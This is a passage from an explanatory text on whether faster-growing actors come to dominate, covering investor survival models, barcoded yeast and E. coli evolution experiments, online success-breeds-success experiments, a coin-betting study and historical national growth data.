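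The formula is easiest to derive for two investors, A and B, whose well-being depends on the logarithm of consumption:

1. In a complete market, investors can buy a claim that pays out only after one particular history of events. An investor buys such claims until β^*t* times the history's believed probability, divided by consumption, is proportional to the claim's price.
2. Both investors face the same price, which cancels when one condition is divided by the other. A's consumption relative to B's is therefore a constant times (β_A/β_B)^*t* times the ratio of the probabilities that A and B gave to the history that occurred.
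3. By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of that last ratio rises by an average of *D*_B − *D*_A a year.

The log ratio therefore follows the same equation as under proportional shocks, except that the growth gap Δ is now the difference between the two survival indices.

For example, two outcomes may be equally likely each year. A knows this, but B believes the first has a 60 per cent chance, which gives B an error *D* of about 0.02. If both are equally patient, A's wealth grows about 2 percentage points a year faster than B's, and without noise A holds 90 per cent of their combined wealth after about 108 years. But if B discounts the future by 2 per cent a year and A by 5 per cent, B's index is about −0.04 and A's is −0.05. B then ends up with nearly all the wealth, even though its belief is still wrong.

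Investors who learn can fall behind more slowly. Blume and Easley find that among investors who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and consider the truth possible, those with fewer unknowns to estimate come to dominate. In standard cases, each additional unknown lowers the logarithm of an investor's relative wealth by about half the logarithm of elapsed time. The leader's wealth relative to a rival with one more unknown therefore grows only with about the square root of time, doubling when the elapsed time quadruples.

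### Why complete markets matter

In complete markets, investors can insure against every risk. Investors with the same preferences and beliefs then split all gains and losses in proportion to their wealth, so their shares never change. In the two-investor example, the noise comes entirely from bets that A and B make because they disagree.

When the growth gap is very small, this shortens the time until A is 95 per cent likely to lead. Investors who disagree less also make smaller bets, so halving the gap only about doubles that time, whereas with independent proportional shocks it would quadruple. In the example, the time is about 270 years.

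If some risks are uninsurable, accurate investors can lose. Blume and Easley describe a case in which optimists push an asset's price so high that investors with correct beliefs choose to spend more and save less. That choice is sensible at those prices, but the investors who make it eventually vanish. No real economy offers insurance against every event, so the survival index is a benchmark rather than a general law.

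### How long a mistaken investor lasts

*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) studies investors who misjudge the economy's average growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs eventually vanish, but Yan calls the process "excessively slow". An investor who is wrong by *e* has an error *D* of (*e*/σ)²/2, where σ is the volatility of the economy's growth. When preferences are equal, the gap in growth rates between this investor and one with correct beliefs is *D* divided by their degree of risk aversion.

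| Error about yearly growth | Years for the mistaken investor's share to fall from a half to a quarter | Years until the accurate investor holds 90 per cent | Years until the accurate investor is 95 per cent likely to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 950 | 1,900 | 1,560 |
| 0.5 points | 240 | 470 | 390 |
| 1 point | 59 | 120 | 97 |
| 2 points | 15 | 30 | 24 |

*Illustrative figures, with a volatility of 3 per cent and a risk aversion of 3 for both investors, who start equal. The first two columns of years leave out noise.*

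Investors could plausibly misjudge average growth by half a percentage point. With a volatility of 3 per cent, even an estimate from 36 years of data has a standard error of that size. An investor could therefore hold such a belief for decades without clear evidence against it.

Small differences in preferences can also reverse the outcome. In a growing economy, the survival index also subtracts risk aversion times the economy's typical growth rate. In this model, investors with high risk aversion also dislike letting their future spending rise far above today's, so they save less. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, this term puts an investor with a risk aversion of 2 ahead of one with a risk aversion of 3 by 2 points. A half-point error lowers the index by only 1.4 points, so the less risk-averse investor dominates even after making that error.

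Selection against investors with mistaken beliefs is much faster when they can be wrong about many assets. In a calibration in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013), an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20 per cent loses almost 95 per cent of their wealth in about 25 years. The costs of independent errors add up, so being equally wrong about 30 unrelated assets costs an investor 30 times as much as being wrong about one.

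### Overconfidence and influence over prices

A mistaken belief can also make an investor's wealth grow faster. In 1991, Bradford De Long and three co-authors argued that overconfident traders, who underestimate risk, can come to dominate a market. Many investors with correct beliefs take less risk than Kelly's rule recommends. Overconfidence leads traders to take more risk, which can bring their portfolios closer to the one with the highest typical growth rate.

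If a stock fund returns 5 percentage points more than a safe asset, with a volatility of 20 per cent, an accurate investor with a risk aversion of 3 puts 42 per cent of its wealth into the fund. An overconfident investor with the same risk aversion, who believes the variance is half its true value, puts in 83 per cent. If both start with equal wealth and spend the same fraction of it, the overconfident investor's typical growth rate is about one percentage point higher, and ignoring noise, it holds 90 per cent of their combined wealth after about 210 years. But an investor who believes the variance is a sixth of its true value borrows so much that its wealth typically grows more slowly than the accurate investor's.

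Blume and Easley object that De Long and his co-authors take prices as given, so the traders in their model do not really trade with one another. If overconfident traders came to own most of the market, their demand would raise the price of risky assets and lower the reward for holding them. Accurate investors might then profit from the mispricing.

An investor whose share of wealth has fallen almost to zero can still influence prices. Leonid Kogan and three co-authors showed this in 2006 with a model in which investors consume only at a final date. Investors with wrong beliefs bet heavily on very unlikely outcomes. A pessimist, for example, buys claims that pay off in a severe crash. Such claims can make up a substantial part of an asset's value because money is worth most in a crash, so the pessimist's bets can affect today's prices.

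### Growth that depends on who is left

An independent actor has the same growth rate whoever its rivals are, but an investor's growth in a market depends on prices, which depend on who holds the wealth.

In the earlier example with two equally likely outcomes, the price of a claim that pays one dollar after the first outcome is the average of the probabilities A and B assign to that outcome, weighted by their wealth. While B owns nearly everything, the claim costs about 60 cents although it is worth 50, and A's typical growth is 2 per cent a year above the market's. When A and B are equally wealthy, the price is 55 cents and A's advantage over the market is 0.5 per cent. Once A owns nearly everything, B has almost no money left for A to win, and A grows only as fast as the market.

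A's growth rate stays 2 points above B's because both bet fixed fractions of their wealth. With other investment rules, the gap can change. *Selection in asset markets* shows that if investors' demand for assets responds to prices, long-run prices depend on the whole mix of investors. Blume and Easley similarly report that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because a firm's relative profitability depends on how capital is distributed among all firms.

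A useful test of which of two types of investor will survive is whether each would gain share if its share were very small. If only one would, it dominates. If both would, both survive. If neither would, whichever gets far enough ahead by luck takes over.

Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, found that less accurate investors dominate, or coexist with more accurate ones, for a wide range of plausible preferences. The models behind the survival index use one number for both an investor's dislike of risk and unwillingness to move spending between years. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on Borovička's work, explains that separating these two traits changes the result. Optimists hold more risky assets, which earn higher returns on average. In the standard model, they also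 spend much more today because they expect to be rich. If people are more willing to postpone spending, this extra spending shrinks and optimists can keep up.

With a risk aversion of 4, a growth volatility of 3 per cent and a willingness to postpone spending three times as high as in the standard model, the test gives the following outcomes:

- An optimist who overestimates growth by less than about 0.24 percentage points drives out the accurate investor.
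- With an error between 0.24 and 0.72 points, both survive.
- With a larger error, the optimist vanishes.

For other preferences, luck decides. The 2011 version of Borovička's paper describes economies in which either investor can come to dominate.

An investor who owns the same fraction of every asset earns exactly the market's average return. If the investor also spends the average fraction of wealth, their share of total wealth never changes, however well others forecast. If investors following this strategy together hold more than 10 per cent of all wealth, no one else can ever reach 90 per cent. The strategy requires access to every asset, including private firms.

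### Ownership after full automation

In Becker's economy, dominance is limited because the return on capital falls as capital accumulates and because wages still provide most of the income. Trammell and Patel argue in a December 2025 essay that full automation would remove both limits. If robots can replace workers in every task, additional robots stay useful, and capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent. The economy then resembles Hayashi's case with a fixed interest rate, in which the wealth of several patient households grows without limit but at different rates.

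In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht considers this assumption extreme. He writes that capital income can dwarf wages through accumulation only if the return on capital always exceeds depreciation plus the reward savers require for waiting. If the return falls to that level, accumulation stops, as it does in Becker's model. Ownership might still become concentrated, but wages would remain a substantial part of income.

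If AI advisers also made everyone's forecasts equally accurate, how fast the most patient took over would depend on whether people spend a share of their wealth or of their income. Suppose two households start with equal wealth, and one spends 2 per cent of its wealth each year while the other spends 3 per cent. Their growth rates differ by one point whatever the return, and the more patient household takes about 220 years to hold 90 per cent of their combined wealth. If instead one saves 90 per cent of its income and the other 70 per cent, the gap is one point when capital returns 5 per cent but 20 points when it returns 100 per cent, which shortens the time to 11 years. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5 per cent, so any forecast based on their argument depends heavily on which spending rule people follow.

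Small investors may also be unable to buy the whole market. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. They expect large investors to keep earning higher returns, partly because small investors cannot invest in many of these firms. A reader's comment on the essay argues that rapid technological change would create new kinds of capital that no index covers, and that AI systems would be best placed to acquire them. On that view, even the richest human investors could lose nearly all their share.

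Patience would also have to last for generations. Trammell and Patel note that heirs have often spent family fortunes. They expect more use of trusts that prevent heirs from spending quickly, and suggest that AI agents may find it easier than people to commit to a plan. One remedy they propose is a minimum spending rate, which would stop very patient owners from outgrowing everyone else. They do not think it would be enough to tax consumption at a flat rate and pay out the revenue equally, because capital would still become completely concentrated in the long run. In the earlier models, transferring wealth at any positive rate kept the fastest actor from owning everything. Those models assume that recipients keep and reinvest what they receive, which impatient people might not do.

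## Laboratory and online experiments

A historical contest happens only once, so its record cannot show whether the winner was faster or just luckier. In an experiment, researchers can run the same contest several times from the same start. Microbes suit these tests best because millions of cells fit in a flask, lineages grow exponentially at slightly different rates, and a population can be frozen and revived years later. Researchers have also rerun contests online between songs, fundraising projects and petitions, whose growth is much less regular.

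### Half a million lineages of yeast

Levy, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative evolutionary dynamics using high-resolution lineage tracking*, grew a yeast population from a single cell and inserted about 500,000 different short DNA sequences, called barcodes, into the cells' genomes. A cell's descendants inherit its barcode, so the researchers could measure each lineage's share of the population by sequencing a sample. They split the population in two and grew both halves under the same conditions for about 168 generations, moving one cell in 250 to fresh food every eight generations.

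A generation is one doubling of the population. A mutation's fitness advantage, *s*, is the growth gap Δ between the mutant and its ancestor, measured per generation instead of per year. Levy and colleagues estimated it in three steps:

1. Most lineages never gained a useful mutation. The rate at which their shares fell showed how fast the average cell was improving.
2. The researchers worked out how much a lineage's share could rise through chance and measurement error alone.
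3. If a lineage rose faster than that, they inferred that it had a beneficial mutation. Its growth, corrected for the improving average, gave *s*. Extrapolating the growth backwards gave the mutation's approximate date.

As a check, the researchers measured the fitness of 33 cells from different lineages again in direct competition. The two measurements agreed well (*R*² = 0.81 after excluding some outliers).

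About 25,000 beneficial mutations took hold in the first population and 14,000 in the second. Many more arose and died out, because a mutant's growth advantage, *s*, outweighs chance only once it has about 1/*s* descendants, which is ten cells for an advantage of 10 per cent and 50 cells for one of 2 per cent. A mutant also has limited time to reach that size, because its share of the population grows only while it is fitter than average. By generation 112, the average cell was more than 5 per cent fitter than the ancestor, so the share of a new mutant with a 2 per cent advantage over the ancestor would have shrunk from the start.

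A small fraction of the 25,000 mutations eventually drove most of the improvement. In the first population, about 20,000 mutations had advantages of 2 to 5 per cent, and these drove most of the improvement until about generation 72. By generation 112, about 100 mutations with advantages above 10 per cent were driving it. Ordinary genome sequencing would have found about 15 adaptive lineages, because it detects only those that make up more than about 1 per cent of the population.

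Levy and colleagues explain the change with a simple rule. The mutations that matter most at time *t* are those with the largest value of

*st* + log *u*(*s*),

where *u*(*s*) is the rate at which mutations with advantage *s* arise. Weak mutations lead at first because they are common, and strong ones lead later because their advantage compounds. In this experiment, mutations worth 2 to 5 per cent arose about 50 times as often as larger ones. If we take 3.5 and 10 per cent as typical values, the stronger group needs ln 50/0.065, or about 60 generations, to make up for its rarity. That is close to the observed change, although the rough calculation ignores mutations that arose before the experiment began.

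The average fitness of the two populations was nearly the same for the first 80 generations and then diverged. Thousands of weak mutations had a predictable combined effect, but the best mutations were rare enough for their timing to matter, and they happened to take hold earlier in the second population. One could therefore predict that fast growers would take over as a group, but not which lineages would do so or exactly when.

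A single lineage would have needed longer to dominate. A mutant with a 10 per cent advantage that starts with ten cells among 70 million needs about 180 generations to reach 90 per cent of the population even if no other lineage improves, and many other lineages improved during the experiment.

These times are much longer on an economic scale. An economy growing by 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double. If each yeast generation is treated as one such doubling, an advantage of 10 per cent per generation is a growth gap of about 0.4 percentage points a year, and 112 generations last about 2,600 years. The yeast also could not copy a rival's mutation. Levy and colleagues found that, over the period they used to estimate fitness, the lineages seemed to affect one another only by raising the average fitness that each had to beat. Firms and states can respond to a particular rival long before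 it takes over.

### Leaders overtaken by new mutations

As a few lineages take over, most of the original barcodes disappear, and the survivors' later history becomes hard to follow. Nguyen Ba, Cvijović and colleagues (2019) solved this problem in *High-resolution lineage tracking reveals travelling wave of adaptation in laboratory yeast* by adding about 50,000 new barcodes every 100 generations. Each cell then carried a string of barcodes that recorded its ancestry. They followed two populations in different growth media for 1,000 generations, or about 100 days of growth.

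A lineage's early fitness only modestly predicted its fate. Even very fit lineages lost out if they gained no further beneficial mutations, while less fit ones could succeed by gaining several. In one population, three other lineages overtook the one that was fittest at the start. One of the three then fell behind and later overtook all the rest. In the other population, a lineage that started much less fit than the apparent winner overtook it after gaining two strong mutations. The researchers repeated that part of the experiment and confirmed the result.

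These mutations are lasting shocks to growth rates. In the earlier model of such shocks, every actor was equally likely to speed up, but in yeast, a lineage that is ahead is more likely to speed up again, for two reasons.

The first is size. Levy and colleagues found that mutations that raised fitness by more than 5 per cent arose about once per million cells per generation. At that rate, a lineage of ten million cells gets about ten such mutations per generation, most of which die out, while a lineage of 10,000 cells gets about one every 100 generations.

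Fitness also affects which mutations take hold. A new mutation in a fast-growing lineage is less likely to die out by chance, so even weak improvements can spread there. In a lineage of below-average fitness, only a strong mutation can lift its carriers above the average. Nguyen Ba and colleagues call the result a "rich-get-richer" effect, but less fit lineages still regularly overtook fitter ones. Most earlier theory had treated such reversals as rare enough to ignore.

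The evidence comes from only one population in each growth medium, so it shows that reversals can be common but gives no reliable estimate of how common they are. Nguyen Ba and colleagues expect reversals to be common in larger populations too, because the relevant times depend only weakly on population size.

A large firm may also make more discoveries than a small one because it employs more researchers. But rivals can copy a firm's discoveries or hire its staff, whereas the yeast lineages in these experiments did not share mutations. Copying would weaken the advantage of size and let a small lineage catch up without waiting for a lucky mutation of its own.

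### A less fit lineage with better prospects

A slower lineage may overtake a faster one through luck or because it had more room to improve. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) tested these explanations on one such reversal. Their bacteria came from an experiment that had been running for more than 50,000 generations, with samples frozen along the way. The sample from generation 500 contained several competing types, and later samples showed which had taken over.

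Woods and colleagues revived two clones of the type that eventually won and two of the type that eventually lost. All four were 13 to 23 per cent fitter than the original ancestor, but the eventual winners were 6.3 per cent less fit than the eventual losers, doubling about 15 times while the losers doubled 16 times. If that gap had stayed constant, the eventual winners would have died out after about another 350 generations.

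The researchers then replayed evolution by starting ten populations from each of the four clones and growing all 40 separately for 883 generations, about as long as the two types had coexisted in the original experiment. They took one clone from each population and tested descendants of the winners against descendants of the losers.

The winners' descendants were now about 2.1 per cent fitter on average than the losers', though some of the losers' descendants still beat some of the winners'. The winners' descendants needed several mutations to take the lead. The first major mutation to spread gave them a gain 1.8 points larger than the corresponding gain in the losers, but they were still about 4.5 per cent behind.

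The losers fell behind partly because a mutation that had helped them early on blocked a later improvement. Changes to *spoT*, a gene that regulates many other genes, appeared in 6 of the 20 clones descended from the winners and in none of the 20 descended from the losers. When the researchers inserted one of these changes, it greatly increased the fitness of an eventual winner but did not significantly affect the fitness of an eventual loser. The two groups had gained almost the same number of mutations, so a higher mutation rate did not explain the difference.

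The replays therefore support the view that the eventual winners had better prospects, but they do not show how likely the original victory was, because each type evolved alone. In the original population, the eventual winners had to improve before the other type drove them to extinction. The study also covers only one population.

In this case, the bacteria that were growing faster at generation 500 later lost, so even someone who measured fitness perfectly at that point would have picked the wrong winner. The same could happen with two firms if the one with the better current product had less room to improve it. However, a firm that reaches a dead end can license a different design or buy the firm that owns it, while the losing bacteria could not undo their early mutations so easily.

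A lineage's ability to improve can itself evolve. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a review, describes an experiment by Barnett et al. (2025) in which bacteria had to switch repeatedly between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a short repeated DNA sequence that mutated easily and reversibly, which let it keep switching. The experiment directly rewarded adaptability because the same two challenges kept returning. An actor facing a new challenge might gain less from such a mechanism.

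### When the environment changes

The yeast and *E. coli* experiments that measured growth gaps kept conditions constant or nearly so. This makes a growth advantage more durable than it might be elsewhere. Newer work with barcoded yeast has varied the conditions:

- *Experimental Evolution of Yeast Reveals Trade-offs Between Early and Late Stationary Phase* followed about 500,000 lineages that spent between zero and eight days without growing before each transfer to fresh food. Doing well early in that pause could come at the cost of doing well later in it.
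- *Evolution of haploid and diploid populations* covers yeast that evolved in 12 environments. Adapting to one environment often had strong effects on fitness in others, and these effects varied.
- *Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change during evolution* compares eight sequences of switching environments over 192 generations. The researchers afterwards measured the fitness of 1,578 clones in five environments.

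If a trade-off is strong enough, a change in conditions can turn the fastest-growing lineage into one of the slowest. Such a change is a growth-rate shock that affects every actor at once, but each differently. For example, a new technology or law might favour firms that had grown slowly. A growth gap measured in a constant laboratory environment therefore overstates how long a leader's advantage will last.

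### Songs in parallel worlds

A popular song may attract more listeners because it is popular. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website to test how strong this effect is. The 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

The researchers ran two successive experiments, each with about 7,200 participants. They randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, which saw no information about other people's choices. They divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads, so differences between worlds could come only from chance and its consequences.

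In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity, than in the first, which showed them in random order. The comparison between experiments is less controlled than the comparisons within each, because the researchers recruited participants differently and the share of women rose from 36 to 74 per cent.

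Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity in the independent group as a measure of its quality. Better songs did better on average, but quality was a poor predictor of a song's success in any one world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result. The best songs had the least predictable market shares.

The small scale of the contest partly explains this. According to the figures in Salganik and colleagues' supplement, the average song received about 17 downloads per world in the first experiment and 21 in the second. With so few downloads, a handful of early listeners could noticeably change a song's position. The median participant listened to only one song, so getting people to try a song mattered a great deal. The measure of quality was also uncertain, because it rested on only about 33 downloads per song in the first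 experiment and 46 in the second.

Inequality and unpredictability both changed little towards the end of each experiment, and Salganik and colleagues doubted that more participants would have changed the results much. But a stable ranking may still change later. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the fitter of two actors took over only after 69,426 units, whereas each world in the music market produced only about 1,000 downloads. The experiments therefore show that early luck can outweigh quality over a short period, but not whether quality would eventually win.

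Real markets differ from the experiment in ways that could strengthen or weaken the result. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and media coverage also favour popular songs. But the bands in the experiment could not respond to failure by writing a better song or cutting the price, as a firm might.

### Giving some projects a head start

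In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) deliberately created early success on existing websites, rather than leaving it to chance as in the music market. They gave money to projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter, high ratings to product reviews on Epinions, awards to Wikipedia editors and signatures to petitions on Change.org, choosing the recipients at random. Any later difference between those that received help and those that did not was therefore unlikely to reflect quality.

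The Kickstarter experiment covered 200 projects. The gifts were between 1 and 10 per cent of a project's goal, according to Quartz's *To jumpstart your favorite cause help early*. According to University College London's press release *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), 70 per cent of the projects that received a gift attracted later donations, compared with 39 per cent of the others. On Epinions, 90 per cent of the reviews that the researchers had rated highly later received "very helpful" ratings, compared with 77 per cent of the others.

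In a second study, giving a project twice as much did not make it twice as successful. Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, concluded that the initial boost matters most and that help has much more effect on those who start with very little. A first donation may help a project in the same way that the first few surviving cells help a mutation, by getting it past the stage when chance is most likely to end it.

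Petitions showed the weakest effect. The researchers added 12 signatures to each of 100 petitions, which then received an average of 2.32 more, compared with 1.74 for 100 other petitions. *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) reports that this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.079), although Quartz described it as significant.

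The researchers therefore ran a larger experiment with 400 petitions of their own, all about economic inequality in American states. Each petition started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported it.

| Starting signatures | Later signatures, all signers | Later signatures, without people who signed several petitions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.13 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 4.06 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 4.33 | 0.62 |
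| 59 | 4.49 | 0.81 |

*Average per petition, from van de Rijt and colleagues (2016).*

The effect was statistically significant only in the last column, and it was very small. A petition needed about 150 extra starting signatures to gain one more signature later.

We can roughly estimate how strong the feedback was from these figures. If later signatures had risen in proportion to starting signatures, petitions that began with 59 would have gained about 12 times as many later signatures as those that began with 5. In the last column they gained only 1.7 times as many, which corresponds to a feedback power *p* of about 0.2. In the balls-in-bins model, feedback this weak would produce neither a permanent lead nor a winner that takes everything.

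The petition experiment by van de Rijt and colleagues measured only one kind of feedback, the effect of seeing how many strangers had already signed. The researchers kept the number of starting signatures too low to put a petition on the site's list of popular petitions. The added signatures also didn't mean that more people had heard of the petition and might pass it on to friends. All of these effects together could be much stronger than the one measured. Firms can also use profits from early sales to improve their products, which has no equivalent in a petition.

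### Betting on a favourable coin

Proportional shocks are easiest to study with money. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2016), Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 people 25 dollars each to bet on a simulated coin at even money. Most were students of economics and finance or young employees of financial firms. Haghani and Dewey told them that the coin would land heads 60 per cent of the time. Participants chose the size of each bet and had 30 minutes, enough for about 300 tosses. They could keep their winnings, up to 250 dollars.

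These are the same odds Kelly's gambler faced in the earlier example, so the best fixed stake is 20 per cent of one's money. A player who bets that much on heads every time has about a 94 per cent chance of reaching the limit within 300 tosses. Only 21 per cent of the participants reached it, while 28 per cent went bust. The average payout was 91 dollars.

Many players staked far too much. Eighteen of the 61 bet everything they had on a single toss at some point. A player who does this every time needs four heads in a row to reach the limit, and has a 13 per cent chance of getting them. A player who always bet a fixed fraction of their money could not lose everything, except through rounding to whole cents.

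Expected and typical growth can diverge widely when stakes are large. If winnings were unlimited and a player staked 40 per cent of their balance on heads in each of 300 tosses, the expected payout would be about 266 billion dollars, but the median would be only about 12 dollars. The typical growth rate at this stake is just below zero, as with Kelly's gambler.

The boldest players would nonetheless look like the fastest growers at first. Without the limit, after four straight wins, a player who bet everything each time would have 400 dollars, while one who staked 20 per cent would have about 52. But the all-in bettor would have a 40 per cent chance of losing all 400 dollars on the next toss.

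Excessive stakes explain only some of the poor results. About two-thirds of the participants bet on tails at least once, although they knew that heads was more likely. Such a bet has a negative expected return and adds volatility. The number who went bust therefore reflects poor betting in general, and the experiment does not show how many would have gone bust by betting too much on heads alone.

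The players also had less reason for caution than most firm owners. The 25 dollars were a gift, so they could not lose any of their own money. They knew the exact odds, which never changed, while a firm must estimate its odds from experience. Their bets did not affect anyone else's, but a large investment by one firm may lead its rivals to invest more.

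## The record of countries, firms and fortunes

Countries, companies and family fortunes have grown for decades or centuries under conditions that laboratories don't reproduce, such as wars, taxes and competition. Their records show how long a lead in growth lasts and how volatile growth is, two quantities whose values had to be assumed in the models.

### How long countries keep growing fast

*Good Policy or Good Luck?* (Easterly, Kremer and colleagues, 1993) compared the growth of output per worker across countries in successive decades. The correlation between a country's growth in one decade and its growth in the next was only 0.1 to 0.3. The features that economists usually credit for growth, such as education and political stability, were much more stable, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between decades, so they cannot easily explain why countries' growth rates changed so much.

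Of 115 countries, only Botswana, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan were among the fastest-growing tenth in both 1960–73 and 1974–88, and Hong Kong narrowly missed. Without these five, the correlation between countries' growth rates in the two periods falls by half. Easterly and colleagues doubted that errors in the data explained the low correlation. Overestimating output at the end of one period would raise measured growth in that period and lower it in the next, but leaving a gap of a year or more between the periods did not raise the correlation.

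They found that luck played a large role, especially through changes in export and import prices. A gain from such changes worth 1 per cent of output a year raised growth by about 0.85 percentage points. Policies explained more of the variation in growth than these and other shocks did in the 1970s, but less in the 1980s.

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, repeated the comparison using output per head, with two more decades of data and up to 142 countries. The correlation between countries' growth rates in adjacent decades averaged 0.33. The average was 0.19 when one decade separated the two and 0.07 when two decades did.

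The decline suggests that differences in growth are temporary, as in the earlier model of growth-rate shocks that fade. If the differences were permanent, longer periods would also be much better predictors. If a third of a lead over ten years were permanent, the shrinkage formula implies that 60 per cent of a lead over thirty years would be. Easterly and colleagues derive the same figure, but they found a correlation of only 0.12 between growth in successive thirty-year periods from 1870 to 1988 in 23 countries. That sample is small and the early data are poor, but both results suggest that most differences in national growth fade within a few decades.

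Easterly and colleagues offer two interpretations. In the first, a country's characteristics determine its long-run growth rate, but large shocks obscure it. In the second, technology spreads around the world, and a country's characteristics determine only how close it stays to the leaders. A country learns faster the further behind it is, until its technology reaches a fixed fraction of the leaders' and grows at the same rate. The fastest-growing country eventually leaves the others behind under the first interpretation, but not under the second, where differences in growth rates don't last.

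Regional data mostly favour the second interpretation. Regions of one country share many institutions, so they should be at similar distances from their long-run positions, and little should keep one growing faster than another. Growth in one period was negatively correlated with growth in the next among 25 Chinese and 24 Colombian provinces, and the correlation was close to zero among 20 Indian ones. Indonesian provinces were an exception, but their data covered only the decade after a large rise in the price of oil, which some of them produced.

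### Forecasts that extended recent growth

Economists have often treated fast growth as a permanent trait. Pritchett and Summers recall that Paul Samuelson, in his 1961 textbook, gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s, and that many people in the late 1980s expected Japan to keep outgrowing its rivals. Extrapolation did work for Denmark, where extending the growth rate of 1.9 per cent a year from before the First World War would have predicted income per head in 2010 to within about 1 per cent. But Denmark had been growing at close to the world average, so it had almost no growth advantage to lose.

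In 2013, Pritchett and Summers applied the average historical pattern to China, whose output per head had grown by 9.7 per cent a year in the previous decade. They predicted growth of 3.9 per cent a year over the next twenty years, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. At the old rate, China's output would have grown from 9 trillion dollars to 60 trillion by 2033, compared with about 20 trillion under their forecast.

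Interpolating between their published dates gives about 31 trillion dollars for 2026 if growth had continued and 17 trillion if it had slowed as in the past. Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* reports a projection of 20.7 trillion. That figure is in today's dollars, which buy less than 2013 dollars did, so the slower forecast was much more accurate. Exchange rates also affect the comparison.

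Two of their other tests help show whether an unusually large or fast-growing country might escape the pattern. Growth persisted no longer in large countries than in small ones, but fast growth lasted longer than slow growth. About 44 per cent of a country's lead over average growth carried over to the next decade, compared with 7 per cent of a shortfall, although this difference had disappeared in the latest data. Even with 44 per cent of its lead carried over, China would have grown by only about 5 per cent a year.

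Official forecasters may underestimate this slowing. Pritchett and Summers found that the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2014–18 implied that about 48 per cent of past differences in growth between countries would persist. In a comparable earlier period, only about 26 per cent had persisted.

### Britain, the United States and China

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated output in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* The shares below are each country's figure divided by the world total. The last column comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2026).

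| Share of world output (per cent) | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 1998 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.2 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| United States | 1.8 | 8.9 | 19.1 | 27.3 | 21.9 | 14.6 |
| China | 32.9 | 17.2 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 19.6 |

*All figures adjust for price differences between countries. The last column uses newer price comparisons, so the changes after 1998 are only approximate.*

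No fast-growing country's share has come near half, let alone 90 per cent. The United States came closest, with 27 per cent in 1950. The largest share in the table, China's in 1820, reflects its huge population rather than fast growth.

The present ranking depends on which prices are used. At market exchange rates, Bursa reports American output of 31.8 trillion dollars for 2026. IMF (2025) projects world output of about 124 trillion that year, so the American share is about 26 per cent and the Chinese share 17. Market rates better measure what a country can buy abroad, while adjusted prices better measure what it can produce and consume at home.

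Britain's share of world output fell after 1870, although its growth hardly changed. On Maddison's figures, its output grew by about 2.0 per cent a year from 1820 to 1870 and by 1.9 per cent from 1870 to 1913. Growth in the rest of the world rose from 0.8 to 2.1 per cent as other countries industrialised. In the later period, Germany grew by 2.8 per cent a year and the United States by 3.9 per cent.

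The same thing later happened to the United States.

| Growth of output (per cent a year) | 1820–70 | 1870–1913 | 1913–50 | 1950–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Rest of the world | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

*Growth on the log scale, calculated from Maddison's figures.*

If the United States had kept outgrowing the rest of the world by as much as it did in 1820–70, it would have produced 90 per cent of world output by about 2005. The gap instead shrank in every later period, and eventually the rest of the world grew faster. American growth was faster after 1950 than in the preceding decades, but the rest of the world's growth rate more than doubled. Some of the early American lead came from immigration and new territory, which added to the country's size without making its existing economy grow faster.

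Other fast growers slowed down. Japan's output grew by 8.9 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, raising its share of world output from 3 to nearly 8 per cent. Over the next 25 years it grew by only 2.9 per cent a year. The Soviet Union produced more than 9 per cent of world output in 1973. By 1998, after the union had broken up and output had collapsed, the same territory produced about 3 per cent.

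China's recent rise is the largest since that of the United States, but its lead in growth is narrowing. From 1973 to 1998, its output grew about 4 points a year faster than the rest of the world's. SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026) reports that the IMF expects China to grow by 4.5 per cent this year and 4 per cent in 2027, when it expects the world to grow by 3.4 per cent. If the 2027 gap of about 0.7 points over the rest of the world lasted, China would need about 500 years to reach 90 per cent of world output.

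### Whether poorer countries now catch up

For a long time, poorer countries did not grow faster than richer ones, even though transfers of technology from leaders to followers would make them do so. The ratio of income per head between the richest and poorest countries rose about fivefold between 1870 and 1990, according to a 1997 study by Pritchett.

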